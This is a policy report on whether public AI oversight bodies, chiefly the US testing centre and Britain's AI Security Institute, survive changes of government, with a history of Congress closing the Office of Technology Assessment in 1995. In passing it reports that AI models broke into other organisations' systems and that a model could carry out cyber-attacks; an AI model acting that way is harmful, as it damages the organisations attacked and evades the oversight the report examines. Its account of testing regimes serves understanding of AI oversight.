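# Do AI oversight bodies survive changes of government? Evidence from several countries

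## What counts as an oversight body, a change of government and survival

AI oversight bodies are public organisations that test, monitor or regulate artificial intelligence systems, whether or not they can compel companies to act. Britain and the United States announced the first two bodies dealing with the most advanced models in November 2023. Japan, the European Union, South Korea and Canada followed within about a year, and Australia in late 2025. Five of these seven have changed their head of government since their bodies opened. In three of those five, the ruling party changed as well: Britain in July 2024, the United States in January 2025 and South Korea in June 2025.

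The change of government in the United States drew the most attention. President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI within a week of taking office, and in June 2025 his commerce secretary removed the word "safety" from the testing body's name and gave the body a new mission. This may be what usually happens to young agencies whose founders lose an election, or it may be peculiar to Washington. The answer matters to governments that are still designing such bodies, because they can choose how strongly to protect them from a change of government.

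### Testing institutes and regulators

Most of these bodies are testing institutes. Their researchers examine a company's model, often before release, for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. They can do this because the company has agreed to it. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that each is a technical organisation inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Their research, standards and cooperation with other governments build on these tests.

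The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system safe. The institute's access to models depended on a pledge that leading companies had made earlier that year to its predecessor, a taskforce. The government said only that it would seek the same access for the institute.

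The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, is a regulator. It can demand documents and information from a developer, run its own evaluations, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, including for refusing to cooperate. Testing institutes can't impose fines, so a developer that turns one down loses only some goodwill.

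Araujo and colleagues thought that the early institutes benefited from their lack of powers, which kept them small and spared them the political fights of regulating a large industry. They also suggested that companies opened their models partly because they feared stricter enforcement if they refused. If so, a voluntary institute's access to models depends on whether companies believe that the government might legislate. A new government that rules out legislation removes that leverage, even if it leaves the institute's budget, staff and name unchanged.

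### The institutes founded from November 2023

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States announced its own institute in November 2023, with $10 million and about a dozen staff, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The US institute, called the US centre in this report, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026.

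Japan opened an institute in an agency of its economy ministry in February 2024, and the EU's AI Office started work in the first half of that year. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with a similar body, including France and Singapore. Some of the similarity was only in name. Only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations, and the Japanese institute had said it would not do research and development itself.

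On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link these bodies. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. A UK government press release that day described the agreement as a commitment to launch an international network. The leaders' own text, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, is softer. It describes a "shared ambition" to develop a network, and steps that "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together. It contains no budget, deadline or promise to keep an institute open. The accompanying declaration, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*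 (2024), supports safety institutes and "supervisory bodies" in one sentence but requires neither.

The network was formed, and it too has since dropped "safety" from its name. It has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used that name in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* in May 2026.

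### What holds a body up, and who replaces whom

An oversight body may rest on a statute, an executive order or a minister's administrative decision. A government needs a legislative majority to repeal a statute, while a president can revoke an executive order with a signature. A minister can change an administrative decision with even less formality. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, changed the name and focus of his department's AI institute while visiting the Munich Security Conference.

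A body with a weak formal basis can still gain some permanence from its parent agency. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* (2025), the American institute was created under President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order, but the institute continued because it was part of NIST, an agency that Congress had created by statute long before.

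The British institute has no statute of its own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, rates the institute's resilience as "strained" and warns that nothing would replace it if it lost political support. In 2023 ministers called it a permanent institution and promised to maintain its funding for the rest of the decade, but only if it could show a continuing need for the money. That promise does not bind later governments. A bill that Labour planned after its election would have made the institute an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers, as eWeek reported in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

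Political change also varies in degree. In a party alternation, a different party takes the lead in government, as when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024. In a change of leader, the ruling party supplies a new head of government, as when Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in July 2026. A change of leader can also be disruptive. Burnham immediately dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the institute, and merged it into the business department, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* (2026). Countries where nobody has left office are useful for comparison, because if a body weakens there, a change of government cannot be the reason.

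### Five measures of survival

Abolition means that a body ceases to exist as an organisation and its work is stopped or dispersed. Weakening means that a body still exists but has lost some of its mandate, money, staff, access, influence or public reporting. A government can also delay or drop rules without abolishing the body. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, comes close to confusing rules with bodies when it describes American oversight as having disappeared with the change of president. Biden's order had required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government, and that requirement ended, but the testing body remained.

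Survival therefore has to be judged on several counts:

1. Legal existence, or whether the organisation is still there. Burnham's reorganisation ended the British institute's parent department but not the institute.
2. Mandate, or what the body is supposed to work on. In February 2025 the British government announced, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.
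3. Money and staff. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.
4. Powers and access to models. British testers receive models before release under voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 their institute wrote that the developer Anthropic was giving nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, as The Indian Express recounted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.
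5. Public reporting. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The list leaves out a body's name because that is the easiest thing for a government to change. When Kyle renamed the British institute, he insisted that its work "won't change", and the founding paper of 2023 largely supports him. It had already put both safety and security in scope, and its priorities included misuse for weapons and cyber-attacks, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Most of the institute's function therefore survived the renaming. The exception was bias, which the paper had listed under societal impacts and which the government disowned. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential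 Opacity* counts this as a real loss, since people affected by AI systems lost a way to contest them.

In June 2026, by contrast, the US centre kept the name it had had for a year and went on testing models internally, but it could no longer tell the public what it found. Control of a body can also change with little outward sign. In October 2026 the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, while the centre remained a unit of the Commerce Department.

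It can be hard to tell from outside whether an oversight body still has access to companies' models. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for testing before release. By 11 May the announcement was gone from its website, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The deletion is a loss of public reporting, but it should not be scored as a loss of access, because it is not evidence that the companies stopped handing over models.

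### Three hypotheses

The alternation hypothesis holds that a change of ruling party endangers AI oversight bodies everywhere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes the general claim that elections and transitions often disrupt safety policy because new leaders put competitiveness ahead of cooperation. This might also happen because the incoming party inherits an institution that its opponents created, often based only on a ministerial decision. If the hypothesis is right, the British and South Korean bodies should have suffered soon after the handovers of 2024 and 2025, much as the American one did, and the bodies in Canada, Japan and Australia should have fared better.

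The American hypothesis attributes the danger to recent US politics, specifically government by executive order and an administration determined to undo its predecessor's AI policy. If it is right, oversight bodies in other countries should mostly survive a change of ruling party, and earlier US handovers should have been milder than the one in 2025. The damage also would not have to cluster around inauguration day. The order to stop publishing came almost a year and a half into Trump's term, with no election in between, which is hard to explain by the handover alone.

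According to the pressure hypothesis, economic competition and geopolitics weaken oversight whoever governs. *Position* (2026), a paper on how far testing can verify safety claims, cites the renaming of the British institute, the remaking of the American one and the international summits' shift in theme from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. The paper argues that these changes had different causes, but that all of them moved away from treating checks for catastrophic risks before release as the main public concern. These few changes are limited evidence of a common force, but the hypothesis can be tested. If it is correct, oversight should weaken at roughly the same time in countries that changed governments and in countries that did not. Opposing pressure, such as alarm over what new models can do, should also strengthen oversight under the same leaders. The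 Hindustan Times article describes such a case, in which Anthropic's Mythos disrupted the Trump administration's hands-off policy, though security officials gained influence at the US centre's expense.

These explanations can overlap. The Indian Express also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. If the testers lost access for that reason, the cause would be geopolitical pressure on Britain that came from American politics.

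### The cases

| Body | Opened | Legal basis | Political change since |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: the US centre | November 2023 | Executive order, inside a statutory agency | Party alternation, January 2025 |
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Administrative decision | Party alternation, July 2024; change of leader, July 2026 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Administrative decision | Changes of leader, October 2024 and October 2025 |
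| European Union: AI Office | First half of 2024 | Commission decision, with powers from a statute | New Commission under the same president, December 2024 |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Administrative decision, later a statute | Party alternation, June 2025 |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Administrative decision | Change of leader, March 2025 |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Administrative decision | None |

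Only three bodies have been through a change of governing party, none has been through two, and the oldest are about three years old. The British institute was eight months old when its founders lost power, and the South Korean one was about seven months old. There are too few cases for a statistical test, and a single closure next year would change the overall findings.

The cases also differ in too many ways at once. The AI Office has the strongest legal powers but has not faced a party alternation, so its record provides little evidence about whether a statute protects a body from one. The alternations also went in different directions. In Britain and South Korea, power passed from right to left, and Labour came in with plans to regulate advanced AI. In the United States, it passed from left to right, to a president who wanted less regulation. No country outside the United States has yet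 handed an institute of this kind to an incoming party that campaigned against AI regulation, and such a handover would best separate the alternation hypothesis from the American one.

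## United States since January 2025: renamed, sidelined and still testing

### Biden's order and the 2025 renaming

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI, in autumn 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute within days. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to give the institute details of their models and follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports.

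Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) recounts that Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended developers' duty to share safety data. Trump's own order on advanced models, which he signed in June 2026, requests access from developers but does not require it. The voluntary agreements had a separate basis and survived the revocation.

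The new administration began to redirect the institute well before it changed the name. In February 2025 it left the institute's staff out of the American delegation to the AI summit in Paris. According to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, Wired reported early that year that staff had been told to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in the models they evaluated and to test tools that would strengthen America's position in global AI. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that staff had left the centre, but it gave no number or dates, so it is unclear how many left in 2025.

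On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become CAISI. He attacked "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's main role as "more or less the same". It would go on evaluating models, making voluntary agreements with developers, writing guidelines and acting as industry's main contact in government.

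The mission around that core did change. Under the full list of tasks, reproduced in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, the centre is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to study foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors in them, and the state of international competition. Another assignment is to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an unusual task for a testing laboratory. The centre was to lead *unclassified* evaluations of national-security risks, which left classified evaluations open to other agencies and became important a year later.

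By the measures in the previous section, the centre's mandate therefore changed in the first year and it lost some staff, but it stayed open and kept testing. In autumn 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California who wants to make the centre permanent, told a hearing in January 2026 that it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* adds that he called it unhealthy for each new administration to start a new agency. The centre therefore kept at least some support within the party that took power in 2025.

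### April to November 2026

The centre lost more in 2026 than in the year of the handover. In about April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, as CNA later recounted from a report in The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had therefore started the move towards the White House about half a year before it became public in the autumn.

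In the same month the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards that company. Some officials made the same link, according to the Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

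The centre was still gaining partners under Fall. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed government evaluators to test models before and after release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often handed over versions with reduced safeguards or none. This makes the tests more informative, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and evaluators who see only the refusals will underestimate what it can do.

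The May agreements also allowed testing in classified settings and let evaluators from other agencies take part through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which had been renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. This is good evidence that voluntary access survived the change of party, because the new administration rewrote its predecessor's arrangements with developers and then extended them to more companies.

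The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, and the department gave no explanation. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials had told the centre to take it down while they finished an executive order on advanced models.

The instruction to stop publishing assessments followed in June and was also supposed to be tied to the order. Cairncross and other officials told the centre to hold back its reports while agencies put the order into effect. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre had still not resumed publishing. During the pause, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the public had only the companies and private evaluators to rely on.

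The centre took its third name, CAISSI, in October. The change appears to reflect the president's vocabulary more than any new mission. Trump had started to call the technology "super intelligence" in September. NIST's general web page on AI, online since 2017, now has the title *Super intelligence*, and NIST last edited it on 30 September, days before the centre's name changed.

In a second October change, this one more about power, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the centre or the Commerce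 Department.

Later that month, news emerged of the plan to put three of the centre's senior officials under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by 8 November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement leaves the centre in the Commerce Department on paper and makes it hard to say who directs its work, without the order or notice that Congress could examine after a formal transfer.

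### More federal intervention, less of it through the centre

None of this happened because Washington lost interest in advanced AI. The federal government intervened far more in 2026 than in 2025, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to carry out cyber-attacks. Most of that intervention bypassed the civilian body it had set up to understand such models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the procedure under the June order, Executive Order 14409. A small group of national-security agencies builds a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to it before they release it to a first group of "trusted partners", chiefly operators of critical infrastructure.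 The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

The Federation objects that nobody outside this process can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluations independently and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. According to the Hindustan Times article, some administration officials objected because they believed the order had given a new group the work that the centre was already doing. A national-security memo that the White House published around the same time named security officials in its passage on AI threats but not the centre. But the order concentrates on cyber capabilities, so the centre's testing for biological and chemical dangers has no obvious rival.

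The summer's decisions about particular models followed a similar pattern. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director* says Lutnick told the company to take down two of its most powerful systems. The centre is part of the Commerce Department and seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. Fall also received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities and held meetings with the company. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people the president listens to, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and his former AI adviser David Sacks, and concludes that the centre's evaluations had little influence. The centre was just as peripheral when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's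 GPT-5.6.

Transformer says the centre was sidelined because nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. This was equally true under Biden, but it did less harm then because the government was not blocking models, so there were fewer decisions for the centre to be left out of. Once officials began to block and clear individual models, the centre's evaluations mattered more, but it had no authority to make officials use them, which is partly why its influence shrank.

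According to CNA, the centre still plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, and Transformer relays reports in July that it would be "crucial" to a set of voluntary standards. OpenAI published a policy blueprint in June that called for a stronger centre with more resources, and its executives lobbied officials for this. Developers have a reason to prefer a civilian tester, since security agencies might judge a model too risky and delay its release. Sacks warned that overzealous testing would slow deployment whoever carried it out.

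The centre also faces competition from private auditors. In September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the president, promising internal controls and independent audits. Under a timetable the White House announced on 3 December, the companies are to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim for a first board review of compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no task for the centre. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked in comments to the Associated Press what government is testing for if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a government tester does not depend on the companies for its income, whereas companies choose their private auditors, limit what those auditors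 see and can dismiss them. But that advantage is less useful to the public when the government tester can't publish.

### The centre's money and people

The centre received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which is spread over two years. The lower figure is the regular appropriation, and the higher one is what the centre can spend for now. This difference also explains much of why one comparison puts the budget of Britain's institute at eight times the centre's and another puts it at almost six times.

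The regular appropriation therefore stayed level through the change of government. This is evidence against any claim that the new government starved the centre of money, although a level budget buys less after inflation and the centre's work has grown. Over the same period, the centre signed up more companies and began studying foreign models, while developers moved from chatbots to agents that act on their own over many steps and are harder to test. The loan helps only briefly. At a committee session in June, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, offered an amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans, then withdrew it.

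Transformer reports that the centre still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Keeping such people is hard for any government because private companies pay far more. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre needed resources to bring in talented people for "tours of duty" on testing and evaluation. In January he had said that it should concentrate on standards, which he considered NIST's strength. The change suggests that the White House came to value testing more in those months, even as it took control of the results.

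The centre's technical output is hard to judge from outside without its own reports. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by British testers but none found by the American centre. The centre's smaller staff may have found less, or the centre may have passed on its findings privately, in which case they would not appear in the companies' documents.

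### The bills to give the centre a statute

Congress has never authorised the centre, so a commerce secretary could close it as freely as Lutnick renamed it. Members of both parties have tried to authorise it since the Biden years.

Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. The bill would establish the centre in law and have NIST develop tools against the misuse of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. An earlier version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024 but went no further.

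The larger of two House plans is the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated in June. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, it would authorise $100 million a year for the centre for three years, ten times its regular appropriation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the centre could also pay critical technical experts more than normal government salaries. The draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice.

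That draft ran into trouble over a separate provision that would stop states from regulating the development of advanced models, which most Democrats found too broad. In July, Transformer wrote that the dispute had all but ended the draft's chances of passing in the current Congress, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

One such part is H.R. 9363, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on 18 June with four co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would establish the centre in law, provide $20 million a year and commission a study on whether to move it out of NIST.

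The dispute over funding at that session shows the limits of cross-party goodwill. Obernolte believes the centre will need close to $100 million a year. The House Science Committee recorded that he offered an amendment for that sum and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Lofgren said she would have supported him. Transformer's sources attributed the withdrawal to House rules, which prevent a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, in this case $20 million. The two explanations are compatible, and neither involves opposition to the centre. The committee also adopted a Democratic amendment that would have the centre study trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. That subject goes well beyond the "demonstrable risks" of Lutnick's 2025 mission.

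The committee reported H.R. 9363 favourably to the full House, the last known step for the bill, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

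The new majority may help the centre, since Lofgren has already backed more money for it. But the partnership behind the House bills is under strain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, and may go ahead without him. Her changes would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audit requirements. A Democratic bill that the president dislikes would still need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The modest H.R. 9363 has a better chance of being signed, because Kratsios has said that putting the centre into law is an important part of the administration's AI agenda.

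Passing the bill would protect the centre against abolition, and Transformer argues that it would also partly shield the centre from political influence and help it recruit. The protection from political influence is less certain, because Burns lost his job and the centre lost its right to publish without anyone proposing to abolish it. A statute would prevent this from happening again only if it also protected the director's tenure and required publication. On Transformer's reading, the bill mostly allows the centre to keep doing what it does now, with more stability and a little more money.

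### How far "dismantled" is the right word

The word fits the duty to share safety data, which Trump ended on his first day in office. The five measures give a more mixed result for the centre itself.

| Measure | What the centre has kept | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Its place in the Commerce Department | Nothing, though it still has no statute |
| Mandate | Evaluations, guidelines and voluntary standards | Safety as its stated purpose; the lead on classified cyber benchmarks went to security agencies |
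| Money and staff | $10 million a year, a temporary loan and respected technical staff | Two directors in 2026 and an unknown number of other staff |
| Powers and access to models | Voluntary testing before release, extended to more companies | Most of its influence over federal decisions on models |
| Public reporting | Nothing since June 2026 | Publication of its findings |

Based on public reporting, the centre has been severely weakened but not abolished. Transformer reached a similar verdict in July, saying that the administration had sidelined the centre but that it was not under threat. The centre's budget and organisation chart show almost no damage from the handover, but so little published work is visible that it could appear to have closed.

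The change of party in power explains the revocation, the renaming and the new mission, which all came within five months of the inauguration. The heavier losses of April to June 2026 followed the shock of Mythos, a quarrel between the administration and one developer, and a struggle between officials over who should judge new models. A shock like Mythos could happen under any government, but the quarrel and the struggle had much to do with this White House.

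People disagree about how the move towards the White House will affect the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might politicise technical judgements about areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that treating model safety as a national-security matter brings executive discretion and secrecy, and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He believes such consequential decisions need a public explanation.

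Others see an opportunity, because a centre that works close to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. The events of the summer give this view some support, since an independent centre inside NIST tested an important model but others decided what to do about it. Bringing the centre's leaders closer to the people who make those decisions could give its evaluations more influence.

So far the critics have the better evidence. The White House had already removed a director and stopped the reports before the autumn plan became public, and the centre's appropriation is not known to have increased despite the promise of greater prominence. Both sides could still be right if the centre gains influence inside government but has less freedom to contradict it.

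This kind of influence also depends on which officials serve in the White House. Cairncross, one of the two officials who were to supervise the centre's staff, lost his job in November. He had overseen the June order and told the centre to stop publishing. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* names his successor as Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. She can keep his instruction to the centre in place or lift it without a change of president, party or law.

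## Earlier American handovers: 1995 and 2021

In 1995, thirty years before Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, a new majority in Congress shut down the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in about nine months. The OTA was established by statute, and had a board with equal numbers from both parties and more than twice the money that the US centre has today. In 2021, by contrast, Biden kept the AI policy he inherited from the first Trump administration.

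### An office with its own statute

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it relied on the president's experts for technical advice. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service. OTA's job was to identify the likely benefits and harms of new technologies early. Over two decades it produced about 750 reports and papers, which set out options without recommending one.

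OTA was an advisory body, and its statute barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so it only loosely resembles today's AI institutes. But it was also a small technical body whose findings could embarrass powerful people, and it had no power to make anyone act on them.

On paper it had far better protection than the US centre. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set its policy and appointed its director for up to six years. Executive agencies had to give it information on request, and the board could subpoena witnesses.

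Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *On the Edge* (1995) gives $21.97 million for the final year, and the gap matches a $650,000 cut Congress made partway through the year. The bulletin lists 190 employees. Congress had capped the permanent staff at 143, so contractors probably made up much of the difference.

### How Congress closed it in 1995

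Republicans won both chambers in November 1994. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, remained president, but OTA answered to Congress, so the relevant change of party was the one in Congress.

An authorising statute creates an American agency and defines its work, and a separate spending bill funds it each year. OTA's opponents would have had to pass a new act to repeal its statute, but they could stop its funding by leaving it out of the next spending bill. In March 1995 Connie Mack, the Florida Republican who chaired the relevant Senate subcommittee, said he would do so.

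The House bill that reached the floor in June included no money for OTA, so the office's defenders had to win votes to restore the funding. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed to restore it. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican on OTA's board, offered a cheaper version that would give the office $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service.

The House preferred Houghton's version by 228 to 201, then rejected the whole proposal by 214 to 213. Democrats accused the Republican leadership of ignoring two Democratic members who were trying to vote. The leaders agreed to set aside the result, and the next day the House approved the $15 million by 220 to 204 (AIP, *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote*, 1995).

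This reprieve lasted about five weeks. On 20 July the Senate voted 54 to 45 against a plan from four Democrats and two Republicans to save OTA, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). A week later, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close it. After that, members could only accept or reject the entire bill, which funded Congress itself, and few would reject it over one small office. The Senate's 94 to 4 vote for the final version is therefore weak evidence of what senators thought of OTA.

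Leary (1995) reported in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* that OTA was due to shut on 30 September. Clinton vetoed the spending bill, but only because he thought Congress should not fund itself before it had funded everyone else. An identical bill became law on 19 November, after OTA's staff had left. According to the Congressional Record (1995), the shutdown cost $6.1 million including severance pay, more than a quarter of OTA's annual budget.

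### Why OTA was easy to close

Republican leaders said they were closing OTA to save money. They wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget, and closing the office could provide about a ninth of that. But Fazio pointed out that the House bill was already $26 million below its spending limit. That $26 million was more than OTA's whole budget, so Congress could have kept the office and stayed within the limit.

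The charge of duplication was stronger, because the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, also employed scientists. Ron Packard, who managed the House bill, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that these agencies could take over whatever was essential. Members also complained that OTA was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Congress had sometimes already decided by then.

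Critics also accused OTA of bias. In the 1980s it had doubted that Ronald Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles would work. Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". In one paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused one of OTA's divisions of trying to discredit the project, but also praised OTA's independence and quality controls.

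Partisan resentment helped make OTA a target, but it cannot fully explain the closure, because senior Republicans such as Houghton, Henry Hyde and Orrin Hatch tried to save the office. *On the Edge* cites a simpler explanation from Congressional Quarterly, that OTA had no large constituency to protect it and was therefore "an easy kill". The office served members of Congress, and few voters or companies would miss it. The US centre has a stronger constituency, because developers such as OpenAI have lobbied for it.

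### Twenty-five years of failed revivals

Congress never repealed OTA's statute. *Office of Technology Assessment* (2024), a chapter of the U.S. Code, still has sections on the office's director, powers and advisory council. Congress could reopen the office by adding one line to a spending bill.

Rush Holt, a Democrat from New Jersey, introduced bills in 2001 and 2003 to authorise $20 million a year. They had 87 and 65 co-sponsors, but neither left committee. In 2004 he tried to add $30 million to GAO's budget for a centre that would do similar work, and the House rejected the amendment by 115 to 252 (AIP, *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability*, 2004). His amendments for $2.5 million failed in 2011 and 2014. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, tried again in 2016 and lost by 179 to 223.

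The campaign came closest in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill with $6 million to restart the office, but the final act included no money for it. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, has continued the campaign and cited the spread of AI as a reason for it in remarks published by CSRL (2026).

Many Republicans still considered OTA biased. But Democrats controlled both chambers from 2007 to the end of 2010 and did not bring it back either. In 2007 the Senate's appropriators decided against a separate body because of budget constraints, and Congress gave GAO $2.5 million for technology assessments instead.

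That choice made each later attempt to revive OTA harder, because a restored OTA looked more like duplication as GAO got better at the work. GAO had started with a pilot project in 2002 and published 16 assessments by April 2020, including one on AI in 2018. In 2019 it set up a dedicated team of 49 people, with plans to expand it to as many as 140.

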